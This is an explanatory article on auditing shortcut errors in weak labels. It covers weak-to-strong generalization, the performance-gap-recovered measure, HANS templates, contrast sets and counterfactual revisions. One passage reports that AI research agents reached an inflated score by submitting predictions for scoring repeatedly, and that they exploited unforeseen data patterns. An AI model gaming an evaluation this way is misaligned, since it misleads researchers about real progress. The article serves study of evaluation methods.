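# Counterexample and contrast test sets for auditing shortcut errors in weak labels

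## What an audit of weak labels has to find out

A machine-learning classifier learns from labeled examples, such as photographs labeled with the name of the bird they show, or pairs of chatbot replies with the better one marked. Reliable labels cost money, and some tasks are too hard for anyone available to label well, so developers often get labels from a cheaper or less capable source, such as a small model, a hand-written rule or a person without the relevant expertise. When these labels are used to train a more capable model, the source is a *weak labeler* (some authors write "weak supervisor" or "weak teacher"), and every label it gives is a *weak label*, whether or not it is correct. The model trained on them is the *strong student*.

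An audit of weak labels has to find out whether the labeler's mistakes follow a pattern. Patterned mistakes are worse than scattered ones, which do limited harm because a student model that sees enough examples can average them out. A labeler that relies on a superficial cue will err in the same direction whenever the cue misleads, and the student may learn that pattern along with the task. Audits look for such patterns using test examples that people have picked or written so that the cue gives the wrong answer.

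### Weak labelers and strong students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the standard experiment, to study what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves. Such models did not yet exist, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor. For the language tasks, they split each dataset in half and fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the first half with *gold labels*, which are labels they trusted as correct. (Fine-tuning is further training, on one task, of a model that has already learned from a large body of general data.) The small model then labeled the second half, and the team fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those labels. They also separately fine-tuned the large model on gold labels. This *ceiling model* gives an estimate of how well the large model could have done with good supervision.

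In the text version, a model of roughly GPT-2's ability labeled examples for GPT-4, on tasks such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct. GPT-4 ended up more accurate than its labeler, and typically closed about half the gap between the labeler's accuracy and the ceiling. In the image version, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet. The student was a linear classifier that used features from DINO, a vision model trained on images without labels. The team tested it on another 10,000 photographs.

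Burns and colleagues call the fraction of the distance that the student covers the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak labeler}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak labeler}}$$

Each term is an accuracy on the same gold-labeled test set. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its labeler, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the ceiling model. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the photographs, the student on 64.2% and the ceiling model on 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, a PGR of about 0.42. A less accurate student can have a higher PGR if its ceiling is also lower. A less capable DINO student reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was 0.58 because its ceiling was just 63.7%.

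Researchers still use PGR, and it can vary widely with the method and the setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had a half-billion-parameter model label which of two chat replies is better, then trained a four-billion-parameter student on the labels. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning known methods and got a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents got 0.97 in five days, but that score is inflated because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

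A more basic limitation for an audit is that PGR's terms are all averages over a test set, so PGR can't show which mistakes remain. A student with a PGR of 0.5 may have corrected all of its labeler's random errors and kept all the systematic ones.

### Shortcuts, and why a random sample hides them

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't determine it, so it fails on some inputs. For example, a classifier that recognizes cows by the grass they stand on misses a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) also describes a model that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict the label because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals.

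In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the original images equally well: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). More images of the same kind, however many, could not have distinguished between these rules.

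Newer models still rely on shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that large language models relied on a link between a sentence's syntax and the domain it comes from.

The standard check on a classifier or weak labeler is to measure its accuracy on a held-out random sample of the data. But *counterexamples*, the inputs on which following the shortcut gives the wrong label, may be very rare in the data, and so about as rare in the sample.

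A well-studied case comes from *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built the large NLI dataset MNLI by showing crowdworkers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels. One tempting shortcut for such data is word overlap, which means answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. This works for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but does not entail the hypothesis.

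*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that this shortcut gives the right label on 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training set and the wrong one on 261. A model that follows it will be right on 89% of the pairs where it applies. The 261 counterexamples make up about 0.07% of the training set's 392,702 pairs. At that rate, a random test sample of 10,000 pairs would hold about seven, and a labeler that got all seven wrong would lose 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. Nobody would notice a loss that small, because the gold labels are themselves majority votes among five annotators, and a single annotator's label differs from the majority about 11% of the time.

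Only 128 of the 261 pairs count as evidence against the shortcut. In the other 133, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model can get these right with a second shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, and still use word overlap everywhere else.

MNLI is an extreme case, so here is an invented one with rounder numbers. Suppose a weak labeler assigns one of two labels to each of 10,000 items, and 2% of the items are counterexamples to a shortcut it uses. It labels 95% of the ordinary items and 10% of the counterexamples correctly.

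| Part of the pool (invented) | Items | Accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 9,800 | 95% | 490 |
| Counterexamples | 200 | 10% | 180 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 93.3% | 670 |

Overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 10% = 93.3%, only 1.7 points below the 95% that the labeler would score without the shortcut. Yet the labeler gets nearly every counterexample wrong, and counterexamples account for more than a quarter of its errors despite being only 2% of the pool. A random check of 500 items would contain about ten counterexamples, and its accuracy estimate would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a shortfall of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance. Deliberately collecting 50 counterexamples would leave little doubt, because the labeler would get about five right, while one without the shortcut would get 47 or 48.

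If a dataset records the shortcut feature for every item, an auditor can make the same comparison across *groups*, each containing all the examples that share both a label and a value of the shortcut feature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made four groups by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water and land, usually putting waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, which hid an accuracy of 60.0% in its worst group.

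### Three questions

An audit of weak labels has three things to find out:

1. Does the labeler use the shortcut?
2. Does the student trained on its labels copy the error?
3. Which shortcuts has nobody tested?

Counterexamples can answer the first of these questions fairly directly, given enough of them and some ordinary items of similar difficulty for comparison. An audit also has to test the student, which may not pick up the labeler's bias and may be biased even when the labeler is clean.

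In the invented pool, 180 of the 200 items that could have taught the student that the shortcut fails now carry the label that the shortcut predicts. The student may learn the shortcut from them. Or it may be able to do the task well already from pretraining, treat 180 wrong labels among 10,000 as noise, and get most counterexamples right. The labeler's score on the counterexamples is 10% in both cases. Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their labelers' errors but still outperformed them. When they built sets of weak labels with identical error rates but different patterns of error, the resulting students differed widely.

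Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical reason. Split the labeler's error into a part that the student is able to represent, $e_{\text{in}}$, and a part that it cannot, $e_{\text{out}}$. In the simplest version of their model, the mean squared errors are

$$\text{labeler} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2,$$

where $A$ is the error that the student would have made with clean labels. The student takes over the first part in full and filters out the second. Measuring the labeler gives only the sum of the two parts, and the student's error depends on how that sum divides. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the labelers have the same average squared error, 5, while the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

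The theorems cover linear students and squared loss, and the experiments are synthetic, so the numbers are weak evidence about a fine-tuned language model. The mechanism is still worth taking seriously, but it offers little reassurance about shortcuts. A strong language model can presumably represent "all these words occur in the premise" easily. If so, this kind of filtering would not remove the error, and any protection would have to come from something else, such as what the student learned in pretraining.

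The data matter as well as the two models. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that errors in weak labels can pass to the student unless the data allow the strong model to reliably correct them. A shortcut can also enter through both the examples that trained the labeler and the pool it labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, find that the student's advantage over its labeler tends to shrink as the share of rare cases (camels away from the desert, for example) differs more between those two datasets. So the same labeler, with the same score on a set of counterexamples, can produce quite different students depending on the pool it labels.

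A student can also get counterexamples wrong even when its labels are fine. The models that McCoy and colleagues tested had learned from MNLI's own labels, with no weak labeler involved, and they still behaved as if they had adopted word overlap. An audit therefore needs the ceiling model. If the ceiling model makes the same mistake, the weak labels probably did not cause it. An *inherited error* is a mistake that the student learned from the weak labels and that the ceiling model does not make.

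Counterexamples can miss shortcuts that nobody has thought of, because each one tests a particular rule. A labeler can pass a test for word overlap while relying on a different shortcut. Wen and colleagues tried to remove such patterns from their data. In their coding task, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that difficulty would not reveal the label, and they drew solutions from several language models so that no single model's style would dominate. Their AI agents still worked out how to group the solutions by the model that wrote them, and which groups contained more correct ones. In the mathematics task, the agents found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often right. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Methods that exploited such patterns also did well under the usual safeguard against shortcuts, which is to test on data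 that deliberately differ from the training data. The team used problems from another source in mathematics and harder problems from the same source in coding.

### The kinds of test set

Researchers have built five main kinds of test set that can serve in such an audit:

- Templates are sentence frames that a program fills with words to make counterexamples to a named shortcut, as McCoy and colleagues did for their test set HANS.
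- Contrast sets, which *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines, and counterfactual revisions start from real examples and make small edits that change the correct label.
- Adversarial rounds collect examples that people write while trying to fool a model.
- Group-annotated images carry a record of the shortcut feature, such as the background, next to the label.
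- Edited preference pairs put a changed answer beside another answer to the same question, to test whoever or whatever judges which is better.

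## Writing templates that contradict a named shortcut

A program can fill the slots of a single template thousands of times. If the template fixes the correct label whatever words go in, nobody has to annotate the resulting sentences. Templates are therefore an easy way to produce counterexamples that rarely appear in real data. The best-known set of this kind is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues built to test for word overlap and two related shortcuts. Researchers were still using it in late 2026, and the steps used to build it also work for other tasks.

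### From a rule to a list of constructions

Writing templates starts with a rule precise enough for a program to apply. "The labeler relies too much on wording" is too vague. The word-overlap rule is precise enough because it gives a definite answer for each pair it covers, so it can be wrong on specific pairs. HANS tests three such rules, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics. They call the word-overlap rule "lexical overlap."

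| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is | A pair where it is right | A pair where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
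| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The last two rules differ in whether the words must form a grammatical unit. In "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" are adjacent but don't form a unit, because "near the lawyer" describes the senator. In "If the actor slept", the words "the actor slept" are a unit because they form a clause.

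The three rules are nested, because every constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of its words, and every unbroken run uses only words from the premise. A counterexample to the constituent rule therefore contradicts the other two as well, and a model that gets it wrong could be following any of the three. McCoy and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by keeping the narrower cases out of the broader sets. The hypothesis is never a constituent of the premise in the subsequence items and never an unbroken run of it in the lexical-overlap items, so neither of the narrower rules can explain a model's errors on the lexical-overlap items.

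For each rule, the team then listed five constructions where it gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one, making 30 *subcases* in all. Lexical overlap fails, for instance, when the hypothesis swaps subject and object, or when it makes a passive sentence active without exchanging the two nouns. Several of the subsequence cases came from psycholinguistics, where researchers use sentences like "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" because people misread them too.

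A test set needs constructions where the shortcut works as well as ones where it fails. Otherwise, a model that rejected every pair would get a perfect score. It also helps to include the same construction under both labels. HANS has passives, conjunctions, relative clauses and prepositional phrases in both examples where the hypothesis follows from the premise and examples where it doesn't, so the construction alone doesn't determine the label.

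### Filling the frames

One subsequence frame is "The N1 P the N2 V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. It yields the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran", which is paired with the hypothesis "The actor ran". The program made 1,000 pairs for each subcase, or 30,000 in all, split evenly between the two labels.

McCoy and colleagues started from a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject for every verb and a plausible object for every verb that takes one. If they had filled the templates at random, a program could have paired "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student", which a model can reject as absurd without using the premise. Where a template needed more words, they checked the additions by hand. They also required each verb to appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in every pattern that its template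 used. For example, to judge correctly that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", a model has to handle a whole clause after "believed".

MNLI has three labels, but HANS has only "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between "neutral" and "contradiction" was often unclear for its sentences. For example, the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" are strictly a neutral pair, since the two may have helped each other. But most readers would take the premise to imply that the actor did not help, and MNLI's annotators could reasonably have labeled such a pair a contradiction. Penalizing a model for choosing the wrong one of these two labels would add noise unrelated to word overlap.

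McCoy and colleagues scored three-label models by taking the top label and counting both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. An alternative is to add the probabilities of those two labels and compare the sum with the probability of entailment. The two methods give different results when a model assigns 40% to entailment and 30% to each of the others, but this seldom mattered because the models nearly always put more than half of the probability on one label. It could matter for a less confident weak labeler, so an auditor should choose the method before looking at the scores.

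A template's label can also be wrong, or its sentences can be so odd that errors on them mean little. McCoy and colleagues checked for both problems by giving a sample of HANS to people. Three linguists who didn't know the project agreed with the template labels 97% of the time. Crowdworkers agreed 76% of the time, compared with 92% for the same population on MNLI, so the sentences are hard. But they were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs. If they had been following word overlap, they would have done far better on the entailed pairs.

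### Why the two halves need separate scores

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, then a state-of-the-art pretrained language model. The models scored between 67% and 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they correctly labeled 93% to 100% of the entailed pairs, depending on the model and the heuristic, but 1% to 16% of the non-entailed pairs. Their overall accuracy on HANS was between 50% and 55%.

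An overall score near 50% looks like guessing, and here it is nothing of the sort. Because the halves are equal in size,

$$\text{overall} = \frac{a_E + a_N}{2},$$

where $a_E$ is accuracy on the entailed pairs and $a_N$ is accuracy on the non-entailed ones. A model that follows the heuristics exactly has $a_E = 100\%$ and $a_N = 0\%$, which averages to 50%, as *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) notes. A coin flip gives 50% on each half. A model that picks one of MNLI's three labels at random gets about 33% and 67%, and one that never answers "entailment" gets 0% and 100%. All of them score 50% overall, and only one of them is using the shortcut.

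If a paper reports only the overall score, the formula still gives a lower bound on $a_N$. Neither half can score above 100%, so $a_N$ is at least twice the overall score minus 100%. An overall score of 94% guarantees at least 88% on the counterexamples, while 75% guarantees only 50%.

Even separate scores for the two halves hide large differences between constructions. BERT got 39% of the non-entailed conjunctions right ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists") and none of the subject-object swaps. It rejected about half of the hypotheses taken from the clause after "if" or "unless", but almost always answered "entailment" when the hypothesis was the sentence's other clause. It also did worse on the subsequence items (4%) than on the constituent items (16%), although the constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule.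 McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model may adopt a broad rule and make exceptions to it, or that the constructions they chose for one rule were harder.

### Scores since 2019

Fine-tuned models have improved unevenly. For *UNMASK*, a paper on finding shortcuts automatically, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, on MNLI three times each. BERT did no better than in 2019, and its score on the lexical-overlap counterexamples varied widely between the three runs. RoBERTa got 81% of those right, but only 30% of the subsequence counterexamples and 41% of the constituent ones. Anyone who saw only its overall score of 74% would probably miss these weaknesses. Size helps to some extent. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) reports overall scores of 74% for the large version of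 BERT and 79% for a three-billion-parameter version of T5.

All these models learned the task from MNLI and may have picked up the shortcut there. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a test of a 530-billion-parameter model on HANS using prompts alone, without training on MNLI. The model scored 52% with no solved examples in the prompt, 60% with one and 73% with several. The team attributed the 52% largely to bias in the model, so that score is poor evidence for or against the overlap shortcut.

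The newest scores are in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), which covers five models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The smallest, Tev1-0.8B (0.8 billion parameters), scored 66%. Its errors were concentrated on non-entailed subsequence and constituent items, where RoBERTa was also weakest. The other four, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, scored 89% to 94%.

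| Model | HANS overall | Accuracy on the counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI (2019) | 55% | 12% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI (2026) | 52% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI (2026) | 74% | 50% |
| T5, 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MNLI | 79% | at least 58% |
| Megatron-Turing, several solved examples | 73% | at least 46% |
| Tev1-0.8B | 66% | at least 33% |
| Clef-27B, the largest of Delaunay's models | 94% | at least 88% |

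The exact figures in the last column are averages over the three heuristics, and the minimums follow from the formula above, assuming equal halves.

So it is no longer safe to assume that a current model of moderate size uses the overlap shortcut, but the small models that people are likely to use as cheap labelers may still use it. The high scores could hide a weakness in one construction, because Delaunay used only 150 or 300 pairs per model, which leaves about ten items or fewer for each of the 15 subcases where the heuristics fail. HANS has also been public since 2019, so newer models may have been trained on its sentences, which could inflate their scores.

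In the same paper, Gemma4-8B, a general-purpose language model, scored 81% on HANS when Delaunay read its answer from the probabilities of a single output token. It scored 54% when it had to write its answer and probabilities in a structured format. An audit should therefore query the labeler in exactly the way that will produce the weak labels.

### How a model can pass and keep the shortcut

Templates have regularities, and a model can learn them without learning the task. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs to MNLI's training data, built from the same 30 subcases as HANS but with none of its sentences. BERT trained on the combined data scored 100% (rounded to the nearest point) on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI barely changed.

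To find out what BERT had learned, they retrained it with some subcases left out and tested it on those. It generalized to some of them. On sentences like "Probably the artists saw the authors", which doesn't entail that the artists saw the authors, accuracy rose from 8% to 84% although the training data had no sentences of this type. But BERT had originally labeled every entailed passive correctly, because word overlap gives the right answer for them, and when its new training data included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, it got every entailed passive wrong. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

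McCoy and colleagues also tested the fully trained model on sentences that other researchers had written to test comparatives, like "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". In the counterexamples, the hypothesis swaps the two animals, which changes the meaning but keeps the same words. Training on the HANS-like pairs raised BERT's accuracy on short counterexamples from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. The trained model had a perfect HANS score but still answered "entailment" for two-thirds of the long counterexamples. McCoy and colleagues suspect that length made the difference, because most HANS sentences are short.

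Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, looked for training examples that would teach something more general. They swapped subject and object in ordinary MNLI sentences, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" gave the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", labeled as not entailed. These examples have the vocabulary and variety of real text but lack the controls that HANS has. Many of the sentences are silly, and some labels are wrong (if the buyer met the seller, the seller also met the buyer).

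Adding 1,215 of these pairs raised BERT's accuracy on the lexical-overlap counterexamples from 28% to 73%, coincidentally the same figures as for the short comparatives. (The baseline is higher than in 2019 partly because scores vary between training runs, and this one averages 100 runs.) Adding about 400 pairs worked nearly as well. Accuracy also improved on constructions that were not in the new data, rising from 33% to 83% on non-entailed relative clauses. Scrambling the words of both sentences and assigning labels at random gave no reliable improvement. The most likely explanation, which Min and colleagues favor for these constructions, is that BERT could already tell subjects from objects but had seen too little evidence in MNLI that the difference mattered.

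If that is right, a few hundred correct labels can change how a pretrained student treats word overlap. A labeler that uses the shortcut would get those same labels wrong.

The transfer had clear limits, though, and the entailed half of HANS is needed to see them:

| Heuristic | Entailed pairs, before → after | Counterexamples, before → after | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 96% → 77% | 28% → 73% | 62% → 75% |
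| Subsequence | 99% → 85% | 5% → 23% | 52% → 54% |
| Constituent | 99% → 97% | 13% → 18% | 56% → 58% |

On lexical overlap, the model got better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. On subsequences, it mostly became more likely to answer "non-entailment", and its losses on entailed pairs nearly cancelled its gains on non-entailed ones. Accuracy on non-entailed passives stayed very low, at 13%. Min and colleagues think that BERT may lack a good representation of passives, in which case a small intervention would not be enough.

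The safest precaution is to keep anything built from the test templates out of the training data of both the labeler and the student. If that's impossible, the auditor should hold out entire sentence constructions, since putting new words into a construction already seen in training tests very little.

### Template sets beyond HANS

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) introduced Shortcut Suite, a collection of six test sets for large language models, three of them taken from HANS. The others concern strong negation words such as "never", the position of the informative part of the text, and style. For the style set, the team used an automatic tool to rewrite MNLI premises in the style of the Bible. Rewriting real sentences avoids the narrow vocabulary of HANS but loses the main advantage of a template, which is that its frame guarantees the label. The tool can change the meaning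 of a premise, and the old label may then be wrong, so someone has to check a sample.

Templates also work outside NLI. Delaunay used them to generate 300 short emergency-room notes, each with one or two sentences that determine how urgently the patient needs care. A third of the notes also contain an alarming sentence with no diagnostic value, such as one saying that the family is extremely worried. The shortcut is to treat alarm as urgency. Tev1-0.8B got 64% of the notes right and tended to rate urgent patients as needing immediate care, while the larger models got at least 97%. This pattern is consistent with the shortcut, but most of the notes have no alarming sentence, and a small model may overrate urgency for other reasons. Scoring the same notes with and without the alarming sentence would test whether it causes the errors. A program that builds notes from parts can produce both versions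 without extra work.

### What a fail and a pass show about a weak labeler

A labeler fails most clearly when it is nearly perfect where the rule works and almost never right where the rule fails, on items that people find about equally hard. TinyBERT, a small model in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), is an example. It was right on over 99% of the entailed HANS pairs for each heuristic, but on 0% of the subsequence counterexamples and 1% of the constituent ones. Such a labeler behaves as though it follows the rule, at least when the overlap is complete.

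Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so a labeler that answered "entailment" to every input would get the same scores as one that used the overlap rule. TinyBERT was not doing that, because it was right on 68% of ordinary MNLI pairs, only about a third of which are entailed. An auditor working on a new task should include some items that the rule doesn't cover, to distinguish a labeler that uses the rule from one that always gives the same answer.

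An auditor can't tell from a fail how many of the weak labels are wrong, because half of HANS consists of counterexamples, while fewer than one in a thousand of MNLI's training pairs are counterexamples. Since a program can apply the rule, the auditor can run it over the pool the labeler will label, count the pairs it covers, and have people check a sample of them. Discarding the labeler's least confident labels may not remove the errors, since Tev1-0.8B had an average confidence of 88% on HANS while getting a third of the pairs wrong. The auditor also can't tell from the labeler's fail what the student will do, and needs to run the same test on the student to find out.

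A pass is evidence only that the labeler doesn't follow this rule on these constructions in this vocabulary. The BERT model that scored perfectly on HANS still made this error on long comparatives. A labeler could also pass yet favor "entailment" when most but not all of the words match, which HANS doesn't test. A pass is strongest as evidence when the labeler has never trained on anything resembling the templates and scores well on the entailed pairs and on each construction where the rule fails.

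## Editing real examples: contrast sets and counterfactual revisions

Template sentences are short and repetitive, and each set tests a shortcut that someone has already named. Editing real examples partly avoids both problems. An editor changes an item from a dataset just enough to make a different label correct. The unchanged text may include features that a labeler is using as shortcuts. A labeler that relies on one of those features will tend to give both versions the same label, and so get one of them wrong, even if nobody suspected that feature.

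There are two well-known ways to edit real examples. In a *contrast set*, experts edit test items to find out where a model's answers go wrong. In *counterfactual revision*, crowdworkers rewrite examples to fit a different label, and researchers have used the results mostly as training data.

### Who edits, and with what instructions

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* recommends that the people who built a dataset also write its contrast set, because they know best what it should test. They list the phenomena that matter for the task, then edit items from the test set with that list in mind. For example, one item in MATRES, a dataset about the order of events in news articles, is the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". The picking comes first, and changing "once" to "before" reverses the order. The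 editors should work without looking at a model's answers, since otherwise their edits may target the quirks of that one model.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to edit movie reviews to express the opposite sentiment, while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

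Workers also revised sentence pairs from SNLI, an older NLI dataset similar to MNLI. They rewrote each hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, then did the same with the premise, making four new pairs from each original. For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one worker changed the hypothesis "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which changed the label from entailment to contradiction.

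| | Contrast sets | Counterfactual revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | Researchers who know the dataset | Crowdworkers, 518 of them in the final data |
| Size | Up to about 1,000 edits for each of ten datasets | 2,440 reviews and 9,064 sentence pairs |
| Time per edit | Usually 1 to 3 minutes | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Cost | 17 to 50 hours of expert time per 1,000 edits | $10,778 in total |
| Checks | Differ by dataset; for one, two more people labeled every edit | The team read every review; three other workers checked each sentence pair |

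Examples for some tasks take much longer to edit. Sentences for testing a grammatical parser took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few could be changed in the right way and still sound natural.

Kaushik and colleagues rejected about 2% of the revised reviews and discarded about 9% of the NLI data, so most of the crowdworkers' edits seem to have worked. Some of the remaining labels are debatable. One worker changed "A woman is cutting something with scissors" to "A woman is reading something about scissors", and the dataset counts this as contradicting "A woman uses a tool", though plenty of readers would call the pair neutral.

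### Scoring whole sets

The definition of a contrast set starts from the *local decision boundary* around an item $x$. This is the set of all inputs close to $x$, each with its correct label:

$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

Here $d$ measures how different two inputs are, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far an input may be from $x$. Nobody has a good general measure of distance between texts, so in practice the experts judge what counts as a small change. A contrast set is any sample from this neighborhood, usually of inputs whose labels differ from that of $x$.

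A model can be scored by its accuracy on the edited items or, more strictly, by its *contrast consistency*, the percentage of sets in which it gets every item right, including the original. Consistency also depends on how the errors are distributed across sets, which the accuracies don't show. Suppose each set has four items and a model is 90% accurate on each of the four. Its consistency is 90% if its errors all fall in the same sets, $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ if they are independent, and 60% if no two fall in the same set.

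For each of the ten datasets, the team tested a model that was at or near the state of the art in 2020. Every model did worse on the edited items, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. Five of the datasets show the range:

| Dataset and task | Edits per set | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a movie review positive? | 1 | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM: does a statement support a claim? | 1 | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
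| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 1 | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 2.1 | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 4.8 | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |

The consistency scores are not comparable between rows, because a set with more items is harder to get entirely right. A more useful comparison is between each score and the one that independent errors would produce. For the parser tested on UD English, that would be 0.647 × 0.460, or about 30%, but the actual score is 17.3%. The parser had to attach "with" to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", for instance, and to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". It seems to have had a fixed attachment preference for each combination of words, largely regardless of what came after "with".

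The IMDb result shows the same thing less dramatically. With accuracies of 93.8% and 84.2%, consistency can't be much below 78%, and it was 77.8%, so BERT must have got at least one version of almost every review right. There are only two labels and every edit changed the label, so getting exactly one version right means giving both versions the same answer, which BERT did for about 22% of the reviews. It may have relied on a shortcut that the editor left in place or just missed a subtle change of tone, and consistency alone can't distinguish between these.

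On BoolQ, by contrast, consistency was higher than the roughly 17% that independent errors would give for sets of that size. The errors must therefore have been concentrated in a minority of the sets, perhaps those built on difficult passages.

Models could score lower on edited items simply because those items are harder or noisier than the originals. To check this, team members who had not written the edits labeled at least 100 original items and their matching edits from each of four datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, and 3.0 and 6.8 on the reading-comprehension datasets ROPES and Quoref. The models' scores fell by 9.6, 4.6, 15.2 and 15.1 points respectively. So difficulty explains very little of the models' drop on IMDb but might explain nearly half of it on Quoref.

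A high consistency score is weaker evidence than a low one, because editors can label only a few of the inputs near an item. This problem disappears only when inputs are so restricted that researchers can test all of them, which is impossible for movie reviews. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes tests on tables with a few discrete features, where researchers could query a language model on every combination of values and so map its whole decision boundary.

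### Training on one version and testing on the other

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on 1,707 original reviews, on the revised versions of those reviews, or on both, and tested each classifier on 488 original and 488 revised reviews.

| Classifier and training data | Original test reviews | Revised test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, originals | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Linear classifier, revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% |
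| Linear classifier, both | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT, originals | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT, revisions | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| BERT, both | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The linear classifier, which uses only the words in a review, did no better than guessing on the revised reviews. It had learned to treat "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive. Workers asked to change a review's sentiment had no reason to change its genre, so in the revised reviews these words predicted the wrong sentiment. Training on both the original and revised reviews removed the association. BERT's accuracy dropped much less, perhaps because pretraining had exposed it to text in which such associations don't hold.

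The failure in the other direction suggests that the revised reviews contain shortcuts of their own. Workers who turned negative reviews into positive ones often inserted the same words, such as "great" and "amazing", and a classifier can learn to rely on them. BERT could also distinguish original reviews from revised ones 77% of the time. Because revised reviews are not a representative sample of the task, a labeler's score on them could be misleadingly high or low.

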